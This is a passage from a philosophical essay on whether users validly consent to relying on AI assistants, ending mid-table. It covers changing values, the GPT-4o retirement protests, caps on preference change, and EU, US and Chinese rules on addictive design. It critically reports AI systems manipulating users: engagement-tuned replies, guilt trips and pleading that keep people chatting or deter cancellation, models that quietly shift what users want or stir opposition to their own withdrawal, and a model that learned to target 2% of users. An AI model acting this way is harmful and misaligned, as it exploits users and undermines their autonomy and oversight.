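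Ammann accepts that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case. Suppose Bridget expected to change and signed an agreement barring her later self from ever cancelling the assistant, or one barring her from keeping it. She would have chosen either agreement herself, but it would leave her later self with less control over her life.

### No one has an unshaped self

All these tests face a stronger version of the earlier reply that everyone's tastes come from somewhere. People also use the values they got from their parents, teachers and friends to judge what those same people did to them. Someone who learned to love reading at school is glad of it, but she judges the change as a person who now loves reading. A man who hated company may come to enjoy a full house after twenty years of marriage, and nobody tells him that his happiness proves nothing because his wife brought it about.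 If bootstrapping discredits the changed Bridget's contentment, it also discredits the reader's and the husband's.

Bridget's earlier self had also been shaped by outside influences. Her fondness for working things out may have come from a father who answered every question with another question. If so, the critic favours that earlier self over the later one only because her father influenced her before the assistant did. Unlike her earlier self, her later self has at least lived both with and without the assistant. The critic's own upbringing likewise taught him both to value independence and to approve of valuing it.

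This reply defeats any test that requires a person's values to be free of outside influence, since no one's are. But that doesn't make all influences alike, and the assistant differs from the schoolteacher in several ways that may matter.

One difference is the shaper's aim. A good teacher wants her pupil to have a better life, while a company may want a customer to renew. But private schools want parents to renew too, and some parents shape their children mainly to be obedient. And in the changed history, nobody was trying to increase Bridget's use of the assistant. The aim matters more when things go badly. A friend who saw Bridget losing something she cared about would probably stop and ask, but a system not built to notice the loss would carry on.

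A second difference is whether the influence is open to reasons. When a friend says that most decisions aren't worth the trouble, Bridget can disagree with him. The assistant never said so outright, so she had nothing to disagree with. This counts heavily in favour of influences that offer reasons, but offering them can't be a requirement, because people fall in love and pick up accents without being given any.

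It also matters whether the person can reverse the change. Bridget could cancel her subscription, but she would have to relearn how to make decisions, and she now has little wish to. Some of the best changes, such as learning to read, are also irreversible. But when an influence offers no reasons and can't be reversed, a person who dislikes how it is changing her has no obvious way to stop it.

The number of influences on a person matters for a different reason. A child hears different things from her parents, teachers and friends, and she can use each view to criticise the others. If one assistant advises Bridget about her sister, her job and her diet, and gives her friends the same advice, she may never meet anyone who sees decisions differently. That would make her later approval worth less, though it wouldn't make her consent on the first day defective.

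Children also need someone to shape them. They can't consent, and leaving them alone would shape them too, usually for the worse. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who overrule a child rely on the child coming to welcome the decision later. That is reasonable when nobody can ask the child properly. But Bridget was an adult with her own values, and the developer could have asked her.

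No single one of these differences separates good influence from bad, but together they explain why people give some weight to a former pupil's praise for her school. Former pupils regularly denounce their schools, using the reading and arguing they learned there, so one who praises hers could have denounced it instead. The changed Bridget's praise would deserve the same respect if a fair number of people turned against her assistant after using it as long as she had. If hardly any did, either the assistant is very good or it leaves people unable to find fault with it, and their satisfaction wouldn't show which.

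### Choices nobody can judge beforehand

For some choices, a person can't know beforehand what she is agreeing to, which is a problem if consent requires that knowledge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all become vampires and say it is marvellous, but they also say no human could understand what it is like. The choice is transformative in two ways, because it would teach you something you can't learn otherwise and change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

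In decision theory, people should normally multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results and pick the option with the highest total. Paul objects that you can't calculate that total if you have no idea how good being a vampire would be for you. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question because they are judging as vampires, just as the changed Bridget is judging as someone who finds decisions tedious. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become.

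Relying on an AI assistant is less mysterious than becoming a vampire, because people can try it and stop. The informed Bridget tried it for three months and stopped. She learned what the help was like, but not what it is like to be badly out of practice after two years.

If not knowing what an experience is like ruled out consent, nobody could consent to becoming a parent, so consent must require less than that. A couple who decide to have a child know that they will change, and they know roughly how, because they have watched it happen to other people. The informed Bridget knew this much about the assistant. The changed Bridget didn't know that her values would change at all. Paul's work doesn't excuse her developer, because she lacked a fact that someone could have told her, not an experience that nobody could describe.

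Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), defends a version of the sum. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should give weight to what her past, present and future selves each value, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Different people may reasonably use different weights.

Suppose that Bridget, on the first day, values a life of making her own decisions at 8 and a life of leaving them to the assistant at 2. If she accepts the assistant, her later self will value the second life at 9. If she declines, her values stay the same and she scores her life at 8 throughout. Leaving her past self aside and giving her present self a weight of *w*:

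Value of accepting = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

This is higher than 8 only if *w* is less than 1/7, so Bridget should accept only if her future self counts more than six times as much as her present one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a person who expects to be happy with a change can still have good reason to refuse it.

Pettigrew's method also gives weight to a person's past values. If Bridget were deciding today, after she has changed, whether to keep the assistant, the values she held when she installed it would count, though perhaps not much.

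However, this method is still vulnerable to bootstrapping. With equal weights, Bridget should accept if her later self would score the new life above 14. As long as her future scores had any weight, a system that could make her enthusiastic enough would change the result to acceptance. The scores of two different selves are also hard to compare, which was a problem for the formal model of Bob and the conspiracy theories too. Bridget is protected because Pettigrew's theory is advice for the person choosing. She has consented if she weighs her future selves in advance and accepts, but not if a developer does the weighing for her and finds that she will be delighted.

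### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, so many users got it without choosing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which many people had grown used to. Some demanded it back under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying users. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

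Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. The campaign was still going that October, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) a new proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could keep it without OpenAI having to run it.

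These people had lived with GPT-4o and wanted to keep using it. Their wish could reflect attachment, meaning a bond that makes separation painful, or endorsement, meaning a judgement that the bond is worth having. The changed Bridget's contentment would deserve more weight if it reflected endorsement rather than attachment.

Many users were attached to GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui". Others mourned a friend or complained that they never got to say goodbye. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, suggests that the protests expressed grief over a lost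 attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do.

But people who are grieving can also be making a judgement. A widow's grief is no evidence that she was wrong about her marriage. Many of the protesters also gave reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave such a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% how it wrote and responded, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count in two categories.

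The best evidence of endorsement comes from users who defended the bond itself. In 13% of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, users objected to insults such as the claim that GPT-4o's users were addicted or deluded. Someone who writes "It's a bond that matters", as a user in Lai's sample did, wants the model back and also approves of wanting it, which is what Frankfurt asked for. She may be wrong, but critics who describe all these users as hooked are ignoring what they say.

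The withdrawal also worked as a crude version of Elster's ladder, because it made people live with the alternatives. Some were still campaigning eight months after the final retirement, though they'd had time to get used to newer models. Mere habit would probably have weakened by then, as it did within weeks for the social media users who were paid to cut back.

Wu's sample doesn't show how many users felt this way. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each, and people who lost interest in GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure makes the group look smaller than it was, since it counts non-paying users who couldn't choose the model, but most people evidently moved on. Wu's percentages are also provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the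 model in dispute, sorted the posts, and checks on how reliably it sorted the demands are unfinished.

Bootstrapping remains a problem even for the most thoughtful protesters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. If long use of GPT-4o taught people to value that kind of company, their defence of it is partly a result of using it. The posts can't show whether this happened, because nobody recorded what these users valued before they started using GPT-4o. A fair test would compare their views of relationships with AI before and after using it, and compare those views with the views of people who had used a colder model for as long.

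Some of the attachment may have had little to do with GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6, users protested again, and one said it felt like losing a friend, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*. People may simply grow fond of whatever they work and talk with every day, as they do of an old car. That would make their fondness less sinister, but also weaker evidence that GPT-4o was especially good for them.

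Many protesters were angry about having no say. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest, though only 31 posts used such words. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. These complaints were about how the relationship ended, so they don't show that users chose GPT-4o freely in the first place. Someone can resent a company for taking a companion away without asking, and have an equally good complaint that nobody asked before the companion changed what she wanted.

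*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a post from the first protests in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered his own test. He said OpenAI would be proud if people were moving towards their own goals and their life satisfaction was "increasing over years", even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. But it would be bad, he said, if they felt better while it was nudging them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. The hooked Bridget would have failed the last part while she was trying to cut down, but she would pass it now that she has stopped trying. The changed Bridget would pass the whole test at any time, because she now defines her well-being as having few decisions to make.

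## What would make the consent valid, and what do lawmakers require?

Bridget's approval after two years can't show that she consented at the start, so a developer that wants valid consent has to ask earlier and more carefully. Soft paternalism suggests how. In Mill's bridge example, the bystander holds the man back only until she finds out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. A developer could likewise delay a customer only long enough to find out whether her choice is voluntary enough.

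### Checks on a choice

Disclosure can correct factual mistakes. A useful notice would explain to Bridget what the developer counts as a good reply, which measurements it uses to decide whether a new version replaces the old one, and what tends to happen to people who use the assistant for two years. She would learn none of this from a sentence about using her data to improve the service.

Most people ignore notices, though, and a developer can't disclose manipulation it hasn't noticed. Smith and colleagues could label the manipulation only because they had ordered it. A developer could deal with unread notices by asking Bridget a question before she subscribes, such as what the company counts as success, and explaining again if she gets it wrong. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, say an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information,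 freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. The question would test Bridget's comprehension, but she could answer it correctly even while the app was exploiting her loneliness.

For that reason, the developer should ask for consent outside the process it uses to increase engagement. If it tests several consent screens and keeps the one that most people accept, it has chosen the request for permission by the same method that found the evening questions, and Bridget's "yes" is one more piece of engagement. A letter or a plain email on a weekday morning, with the same wording for everybody, would leave less room for manipulation. It would also help people who are in no state to decide late at night. But it would remove only the influence of the moment. If the assistant has already changed how Bridget sees decisions, she'll judge the request by her new values.

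Asking for consent again after a break helps with drift, where people come to rely on an AI without deciding to. The hooked Bridget never decided to hand over decisions about her sister, and a few weeks without the assistant would at least show her that she had handed them over. The social media users whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back still used their apps less for weeks afterwards, so a break of a few weeks can weaken a habit, but it is probably too short to restore a skill. Bridget might stop reaching for the assistant at nine in the evening and still be unable to word a difficult message, so she may renew because she feels she has to.

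The changed Bridget would gladly renew after a break of any length, because time away from the assistant doesn't bring back her old values. It would help if the developer asked her on the first day which decisions she wanted to keep making herself and why, then showed her the answer whenever she renewed. She might say that she has outgrown it, but she would then be rejecting her earlier answer knowingly, which people who drift never do.

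An easy exit reduces the pressure to stay. If leaving is hard, staying shows little about what a person wants. One-click cancellation removes the contractual pressure, but Bridget also stays because she is out of practice. For her, a real exit would include help regaining that practice, such as a setting in which the assistant comments on her drafts but doesn't write them. A developer has little reason to build this well, since it would help customers do without the product.

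Since Feinberg's threshold rises with the harm at stake, these checks should get stricter as dependence deepens. A short notice is enough for planning a holiday. Before the assistant starts to deal with Bridget's job or her sister, it could ask her to name those as things she wants it to handle. That would catch the version of Bridget who is hooked. But somebody has to keep track of how much of her life she has handed over. The developer is best placed to do it, but that record is intimate and would be very useful to a company that wanted to keep her as a user. Checks that depended only on the amount of use would also be unfair. A man who can't use his hands and dictates every letter to an assistant would have to justify himself more often than someone who asks it twice a week whether to leave his wife.

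### A limit on the change itself

None of these checks stops a system from changing a person before they answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting that change directly. They assume that AI systems will always influence what people want, and ask how much influence to allow. One constraint they suggest, bounded influence, limits how far a person's preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no system.

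Write θₜ for her preferences at step *t*, π for the system's way of behaving, and π₀ for the baseline. The gap between them is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Here *d* is some measure of distance. The system must then keep within two limits:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, so the gap never exceeds a cap, δ.
- Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, so the gaps at all the steps add up to no more than a budget, *B*.

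Suppose researchers could measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how willing Bridget is to leave decisions to someone else. She starts at 20, and her assistant raises her score by one point a month, so it reaches 44 after two years. If the cap is 10 points and the budget is 100, whether the assistant stays within them depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Where she would have been after 24 months | Gap at month 24 | Sum of the monthly gaps | Within the limits? |
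|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, and her views stay as they are | 20 | 24 | 300 | No |
| A typical rival assistant, which moves her up 0.75 points a month | 38 | 6 | 75 | Yes |
| A human adviser who gets her to decide for herself, and moves her down 0.5 points a month | 8 | 36 | 450 | No |

The numbers are invented, and the assistant behaves identically in all three rows. The mathematics can't determine which row is right. Choosing one means deciding which influences on Bridget are normal and which need to be justified, and people who disagree about the good life will disagree about that. The rival assistant is an especially convenient baseline for the industry, because if every company's assistant pushed its users the same way, none would ever exceed the cap.

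Leaving people alone isn't a neutral baseline either. Kanwal and Tran point out that it suits preventing manipulation but not cases where a person's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. An assistant that helped a heavy drinker want to stop would use up all the change it was allowed to make, even though the change was good for him. They suggest a human tutor as a possible standard in education, where pupils are supposed to change.

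As written, Kanwal and Tran's cap limits only how large the gap may be at any time, although they present it as a limit on the speed of change. An assistant could therefore move Bridget the full 10 points in the first month. Slowing the change would also require a cap on how much the gap can grow each month. The existing cap does catch slow drift, which Christman's test could miss, because the formula measures every gap from the baseline and small changes add up. With the first baseline in the table, Bridget's assistant would exceed the cap in month 11.

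Because the formula compares averages, influences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a system were equally likely to move Bridget 20 points up or 20 points down, the gap would be zero. Averaging over all of a company's customers would hide even more. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat 2% of its simulated users differently, and moving 2% of users by 40 points shifts the average by less than one point.

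Nobody can yet measure preferences well enough to enforce such a limit, and Kanwal and Tran only sketch the idea, without experiments. It could still improve consent, because a developer that kept to a limit could tell Bridget on the first day how far the assistant might change her preferences, and she would be agreeing to something definite. She could also raise the limit for changes she wanted, such as coming to like opera.

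Kanwal and Tran have a further constraint, reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not look back at the end and wish things had gone differently. The changed Bridget easily meets this constraint, so most of her protection has to come from the cap.

### What the law requires for adults

Lawmakers have mostly regulated techniques, interfaces and warnings, which are easier to inspect than preferences. The most general rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system if all of these are true:

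- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

This is close to Feinberg's theory, since it requires both a defect in the choice and a certain level of harm. Martin's guilt trip probably isn't covered, because twenty minutes of lost sleep isn't significant harm. The hooked Bridget has a better case, but a regulator would have to show that the evening questions were purposefully manipulative and that these questions, rather than ordinary convenience, led her to hand over so much.

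Franklin and colleagues object that the rule covers distorted behaviour but not altered preferences. They were commenting on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the final text also refers only to behaviour. They argue that a system that learns what people like and acts on it will also change what they like, and that this may affect their behaviour much later, when nobody connects the effect with the system. They want the law to prohibit purposefully distorting preferences too.

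They are right that delay makes such cases hard to prove. But altered preferences usually show up in behaviour eventually, and the changed Bridget's have, since she now lets an assistant handle quarrels she used to handle herself. It would be harder for her to show that her ability to make an informed decision was impaired. She thought about every step, and a company's lawyers could say that she was as able to decide as ever. Adding the word "preferences" to the Act wouldn't help her unless lawmakers also said which changes count as distortion, which is hard to do, as the case of Bob and Diana shows.

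Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no minimum level of harm. But it covers services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, so a private assistant like Bridget's would normally fall outside it. The Act has other provisions too. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Act. The company can respond before the Commission decides.

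American states have started with warnings. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. Both laws also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The notices correct only the belief that the chatbot is human, which few users of companion apps still hold. Bridget has always known that her assistant is a machine, but she doesn't know what its developer tuned it to do. An early version of the California bill would have made operators take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

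China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, go further. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making users' dependence a design goal, required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and forbade providers to obstruct a user who wants to leave. The last rule targets the kind of reply De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

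### The proposed off switch

The most ambitious measure for adults is the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission announced in November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, the act and a separate proposal about children would put the term "addictive design" into the operative part of an EU law for the first time. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both texts and may change them.

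Article 17 would apply to services whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be foreseen to. Adults would have the right to switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- content that plays automatically or continues without regular breaks
- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity
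- rewards for using the service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

Because foreseeability is enough, nobody would have to prove what a company intended. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that the company's own records may be enough to show foreseeability, since a business that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent would struggle to claim it did not expect that result. Cases like the hooked Bridget's are so hard to prove because a regulator must show that the feature was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. That would no longer be necessary, because a breach would count as unfair in itself.

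Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continued use as a decision that consumer law protects. So a company couldn't defend an unfair trick by arguing that the customer bought nothing. They add that, under the proposal, personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, not just age or disability. A healthy adult who is alone every evening could count as vulnerable.

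Several other provisions match the checks described above. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer got a reminder and expressly agreed. Companies would have to provide a clearly visible button for ending the contract, and could not present cancelling as the wrong choice or keep asking the customer to reconsider. These limits would seem to rule out messages like the warning Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts.

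Customers would also get reminders before some automatic renewals. If Bridget paid monthly, the rule described by National Law Review would entitle her to one about five months after she signed up, before the renewal that brings her total to six months. The reminder would not come with a break from the assistant. The hooked Bridget would get it when her habits were well established, and it would be about her payments.

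Critics think the off switch leaves too much to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaigning group European Digital Rights, compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people blamed the privacy rules for the annoyance. She says the Commission considered making companies switch the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want the features to stay off until a user expressly agrees to them.

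These critics have the better argument on consent. If the features are on by default, a company will take silence as permission, even though most of the people who stay silent won't have considered the matter. An opt-in at least requires the user to do something to get them. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred opting in. But these respondents chose to take part and already wanted new rules, so the figure shows little about what the public wants. An opt-in can also go wrong if the company asks again every evening until the user gives way, and the proposed ban on nagging might have to cover that.

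Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company might cite the switch in its defence, arguing that anyone who left a feature on must have agreed to it. This argument would repeat the mistake of treating use as consent.

### Soft or hard?

The informed Bridget's choice is already voluntary enough, so a rule that would prevent her from having the arrangement she wants is hard paternalism in her case. The table applies this test for soft or hard paternalism to measures for adults.

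| Measure | Could the informed Bridget keep her arrangement? | Kind of paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that a chatbot isn't human | Yes | Soft |
| Off switch for engagement features | Yes, if she leaves them on | Soft |
| Features off until the user opts in | Yes, once she has turned them on | Soft |
| AI Act ban on manipulation that impairs decisions | Yes, because nothing impaired hers | Soft |
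| Outright ban on listed interface tricks | Yes, unless she wanted one of the tricks | Mostly soft |
| Cap on preference change | Only if she can raise it, or stays under it | Depends on whether she can raise it |
| Ban on making dependence a design goal | Perhaps not, if she wants a product built for people like her | Hard in her case |

The Digital Fairness Act proposal would ban ten tricks outright, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. A few people might not mind being nagged to reconsider, and the ban would override their preference. A soft paternalist can accept this as long as such people are rare and lose little, because officials can enforce the rule without examining each customer. This reasoning would not justify a ban on AI companions, because many people plainly want a companion.

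The last row needs qualifying. A ban on dependence as a design goal restricts the developer, so by Feinberg's reasoning about A and B it isn't paternalism where users haven't validly consented. It is hard paternalism only for adults who know what such a product would do to them and want it anyway. There may be few such adults, but the informed Bridget could be one.

### Children

A ban that would be hard paternalism for adults can be soft paternalism for children, because a child's choice to run a serious long-term risk usually isn't voluntary enough. Lawmakers can therefore go further in protecting children without giving up Feinberg's principle. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would deny minors access to the four kinds of engagement feature. California's SB 243 already requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break.

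The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 is more specific about AI. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that it would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess a system's risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring the system afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

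The proposal tries to regulate effects that build up over many conversations. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and invites her to come back and talk. No single message is harmful, but after some months she may depend on it for comfort. A provider would have to predict this before it happened, and the proposal doesn't define where attachment ends and dependency begins. Roeingh adds that the proposal doesn't expressly deal with training, which may be what makes a chatbot agreeable and affectionate. A company could remove every feature that looks like friendship and still train its chatbot on the replies that lonely children reward.

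The KIDS Act would also stop a system from using what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except when safety requires it. Memory makes a companion seem like someone who knows the child, so removing it should weaken the bond. But a child who mentioned suicide yesterday is safer with a chatbot that remembers, which is why the proposal has the exception. To use it, a provider must keep enough information to recognise the danger.

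Special rules for children also affect adults, because a company can't apply them without some idea of who is a child. National Law Review notes that the Digital Fairness Act would not require age checks but could hold a business responsible for knowing that minors use its service. The KIDS Act would require age checks designed to protect privacy. A rule for all minors also treats a seventeen-year-old like a ten-year-old, even though a seventeen-year-old can judge many risks nearly as well as an adult.

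The best-known court cases also concern children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jurors faulted the platforms' design and the companies' failure to warn users of the danger. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that negligence law can apply to addictive design without a new statute. It shows less about adults, since a jury may well hold them more responsible for their own habits.

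Suits against chatbot companies raise similar claims. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had endangered children and led some to harm themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Neither a complaint nor a settlement establishes that a product did what the plaintiffs say.

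### Objections from free choice and free speech

Allcott and colleagues found that many people are content with how much they use their devices. These people would find the checks a nuisance. Some might also find it insulting to have to take a quiz before talking to a chatbot, when nobody tests their understanding before they take up mountaineering.

People already put up with checks of this kind on serious decisions, which partly answers the objection. Many countries require couples to give notice before they marry, and few people see the wait as an attack on their freedom. It delays informed and hasty couples alike, then lets them marry. The objection does succeed against heavy checks on light use. A quiz every time an AI helps plan a holiday would be absurd, and people would learn to click through such quizzes if they were everywhere, as they did with cookie banners.

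A more serious danger is that officials who dislike AI companions will keep making the checks harder until nobody passes, and call the result soft paternalism. Pope accused Feinberg of something similar. A legislature could guard against this by testing a check on people who have used an assistant for years, have spent time without it and know the risks. If these people can't pass, the check is measuring whether someone agrees with the legislature.

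In the United States, companies can also appeal to the constitutional protection of free speech. A chatbot acts on its users through words, so a rule against guilt trips or closing questions limits what it can say. The courts haven't settled how far the protection extends. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' selection and arrangement of posts according to their own standards as expression, but it expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Chai's reward model was closer to those feeds, since it scored replies by whether people kept talking. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

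Disclosure rules are easier to defend. American courts generally let governments require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A notice that a developer trains its assistant to increase return visits would qualify if true, but a warning that the assistant will make people dependent might not, because the evidence is disputed.

Users also have an interest in speech. An adult who enjoys a possessive, pleading companion has a reason to object if the government stops it from talking that way. An off switch or an opt-in would respect that interest. Lawmakers could also regulate how models are trained rather than what they say, for instance by forbidding developers to reward a model for longer sessions. A model trained under that rule could still plead with Martin, but not because it had been rewarded when pleading kept other people up.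 A company might reply that deciding how its model talks is an editorial choice like a newspaper's, but that argument is weak if the company trained the model to talk in whatever way drew the most messages.

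## Do many individual choices add up to humanity's consent?

Even if all these checks worked and every user validly consented to her own reliance on AI, humanity still wouldn't have consented to depending on it, because each person can permit only what happens to herself.

Bridget can accept getting worse at wording difficult messages partly because she has friends who are good at it. If her friends reason the same way about her, they may all lose the skill, and then none of them can help the others. Although each agreed to lose the skill, nobody asked them about living in a town where no one has it, and none of them agreed to that.

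The choices also affect people who never made them. Bridget's sister gets messages that a machine wrote, whether or not she likes it. A man who refuses to use AI may find that his bank has replaced its staff with it. Bridget can't waive any complaints these people may have.

One generation also can't consent for the next. Every generation inherits a language, a road network and a constitution without being asked, and few people think this wrongs anyone. That suggests we may sometimes make choices for our descendants, but it doesn't show that they agreed. If dependence on AI harms them, their grandparents' consent won't excuse it, just as a man can't consent to his neighbour's operation. It also matters whether they can undo what they inherit. They could amend a constitution, but they would struggle to recover a skill that nobody alive could teach.

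*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* excludes intended disempowerment from its definition of catastrophe. But if humanity lost control through billions of separate choices, none of which was about their combined effect, the loss would seem to be unintentional even though every choice was deliberate.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People can also each choose to use something they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much each student would want for giving up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about a break for all participating students at the same university, including the student being asked. The average TikTok user would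 have paid $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

The students had a reason to answer truthfully, because the researchers said they would make some of these offers for real and use the answers to decide who got them. The table shows the averages, with a campus without the app counted as zero. The last row is the second row minus the payment users wanted for leaving by themselves.

| Situation | Value to the average TikTok user | Value to the average Instagram user |
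|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and she doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

A person may use an app because she is better off with it than being the only one without it, even though she would be better off if nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*. When they asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out.

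Such a trap doesn't require any defect on Feinberg's list. A student could know everything about TikTok, think it over calmly and join because her friends are there. She has consented to using TikTok, but not to the situation that made joining her best option. The app can also harm people who never joined. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to get others off it, and 83% of them would have paid something.

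An agreement to leave together might not last unless somebody enforced it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked how much users would need to be paid to leave if the researchers had already asked all the other participating students to leave too. TikTok users still wanted $39 on average, so a typical user would want to stay even after the others had gone. A rule enforcing the agreement wouldn't be paternalistic towards users who want everyone to leave, because it would carry out their wishes. But it would override the 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users who weren't willing to pay for everyone to take a break.

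These figures come from a self-selected group, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. The students were asked about a four-week break, and the general break never happened because the researchers couldn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. The averages also don't show how much the students disagreed. The median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept a general break, so these students would probably have voted to keep Instagram and close TikTok.

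Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment shows that a popular product can be a trap, but they didn't study AI, so it doesn't show that AI assistants are one. They found no trap with navigation apps. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without them, although *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses Google Maps as an everyday example of dependence. Nobody feels left out when a neighbour uses an AI assistant to plan a holiday, so that kind of assistant is probably more like a navigation app.

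AI could be more like TikTok in settings where people compete. If every other job applicant has an assistant polish her cover letter, an applicant who writes her own may look careless, though the others have gained no advantage over one another. The programmer who felt pressed to work faster may be in such a trap. To find out, researchers could ask him how much money he would want to give up his assistant while his competitors kept theirs, and how much he would pay to have them all give up theirs along with him.

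### Ten votes out of a hundred

A vote would let people decide on the total effect of their choices, but AI could still change the result by influencing a minority of voters. Suppose 100 people vote on whether their society should depend on AI permanently. Without the AI's influence, 45 would accept and 55 would refuse. But most of them use the same few assistants, which tend to present dependence favourably, and this changes the minds of 10 of the 55. The proposal passes by 55 votes to 45, although only 10 votes have changed.

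Ordinary mistakes would probably not have had this effect. If a tenth of the voters on each side had instead misread the question and voted the wrong way, the proposal would, on average, have lost 4.5 of its supporters and gained 5.5 of its opponents.

| What happens | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
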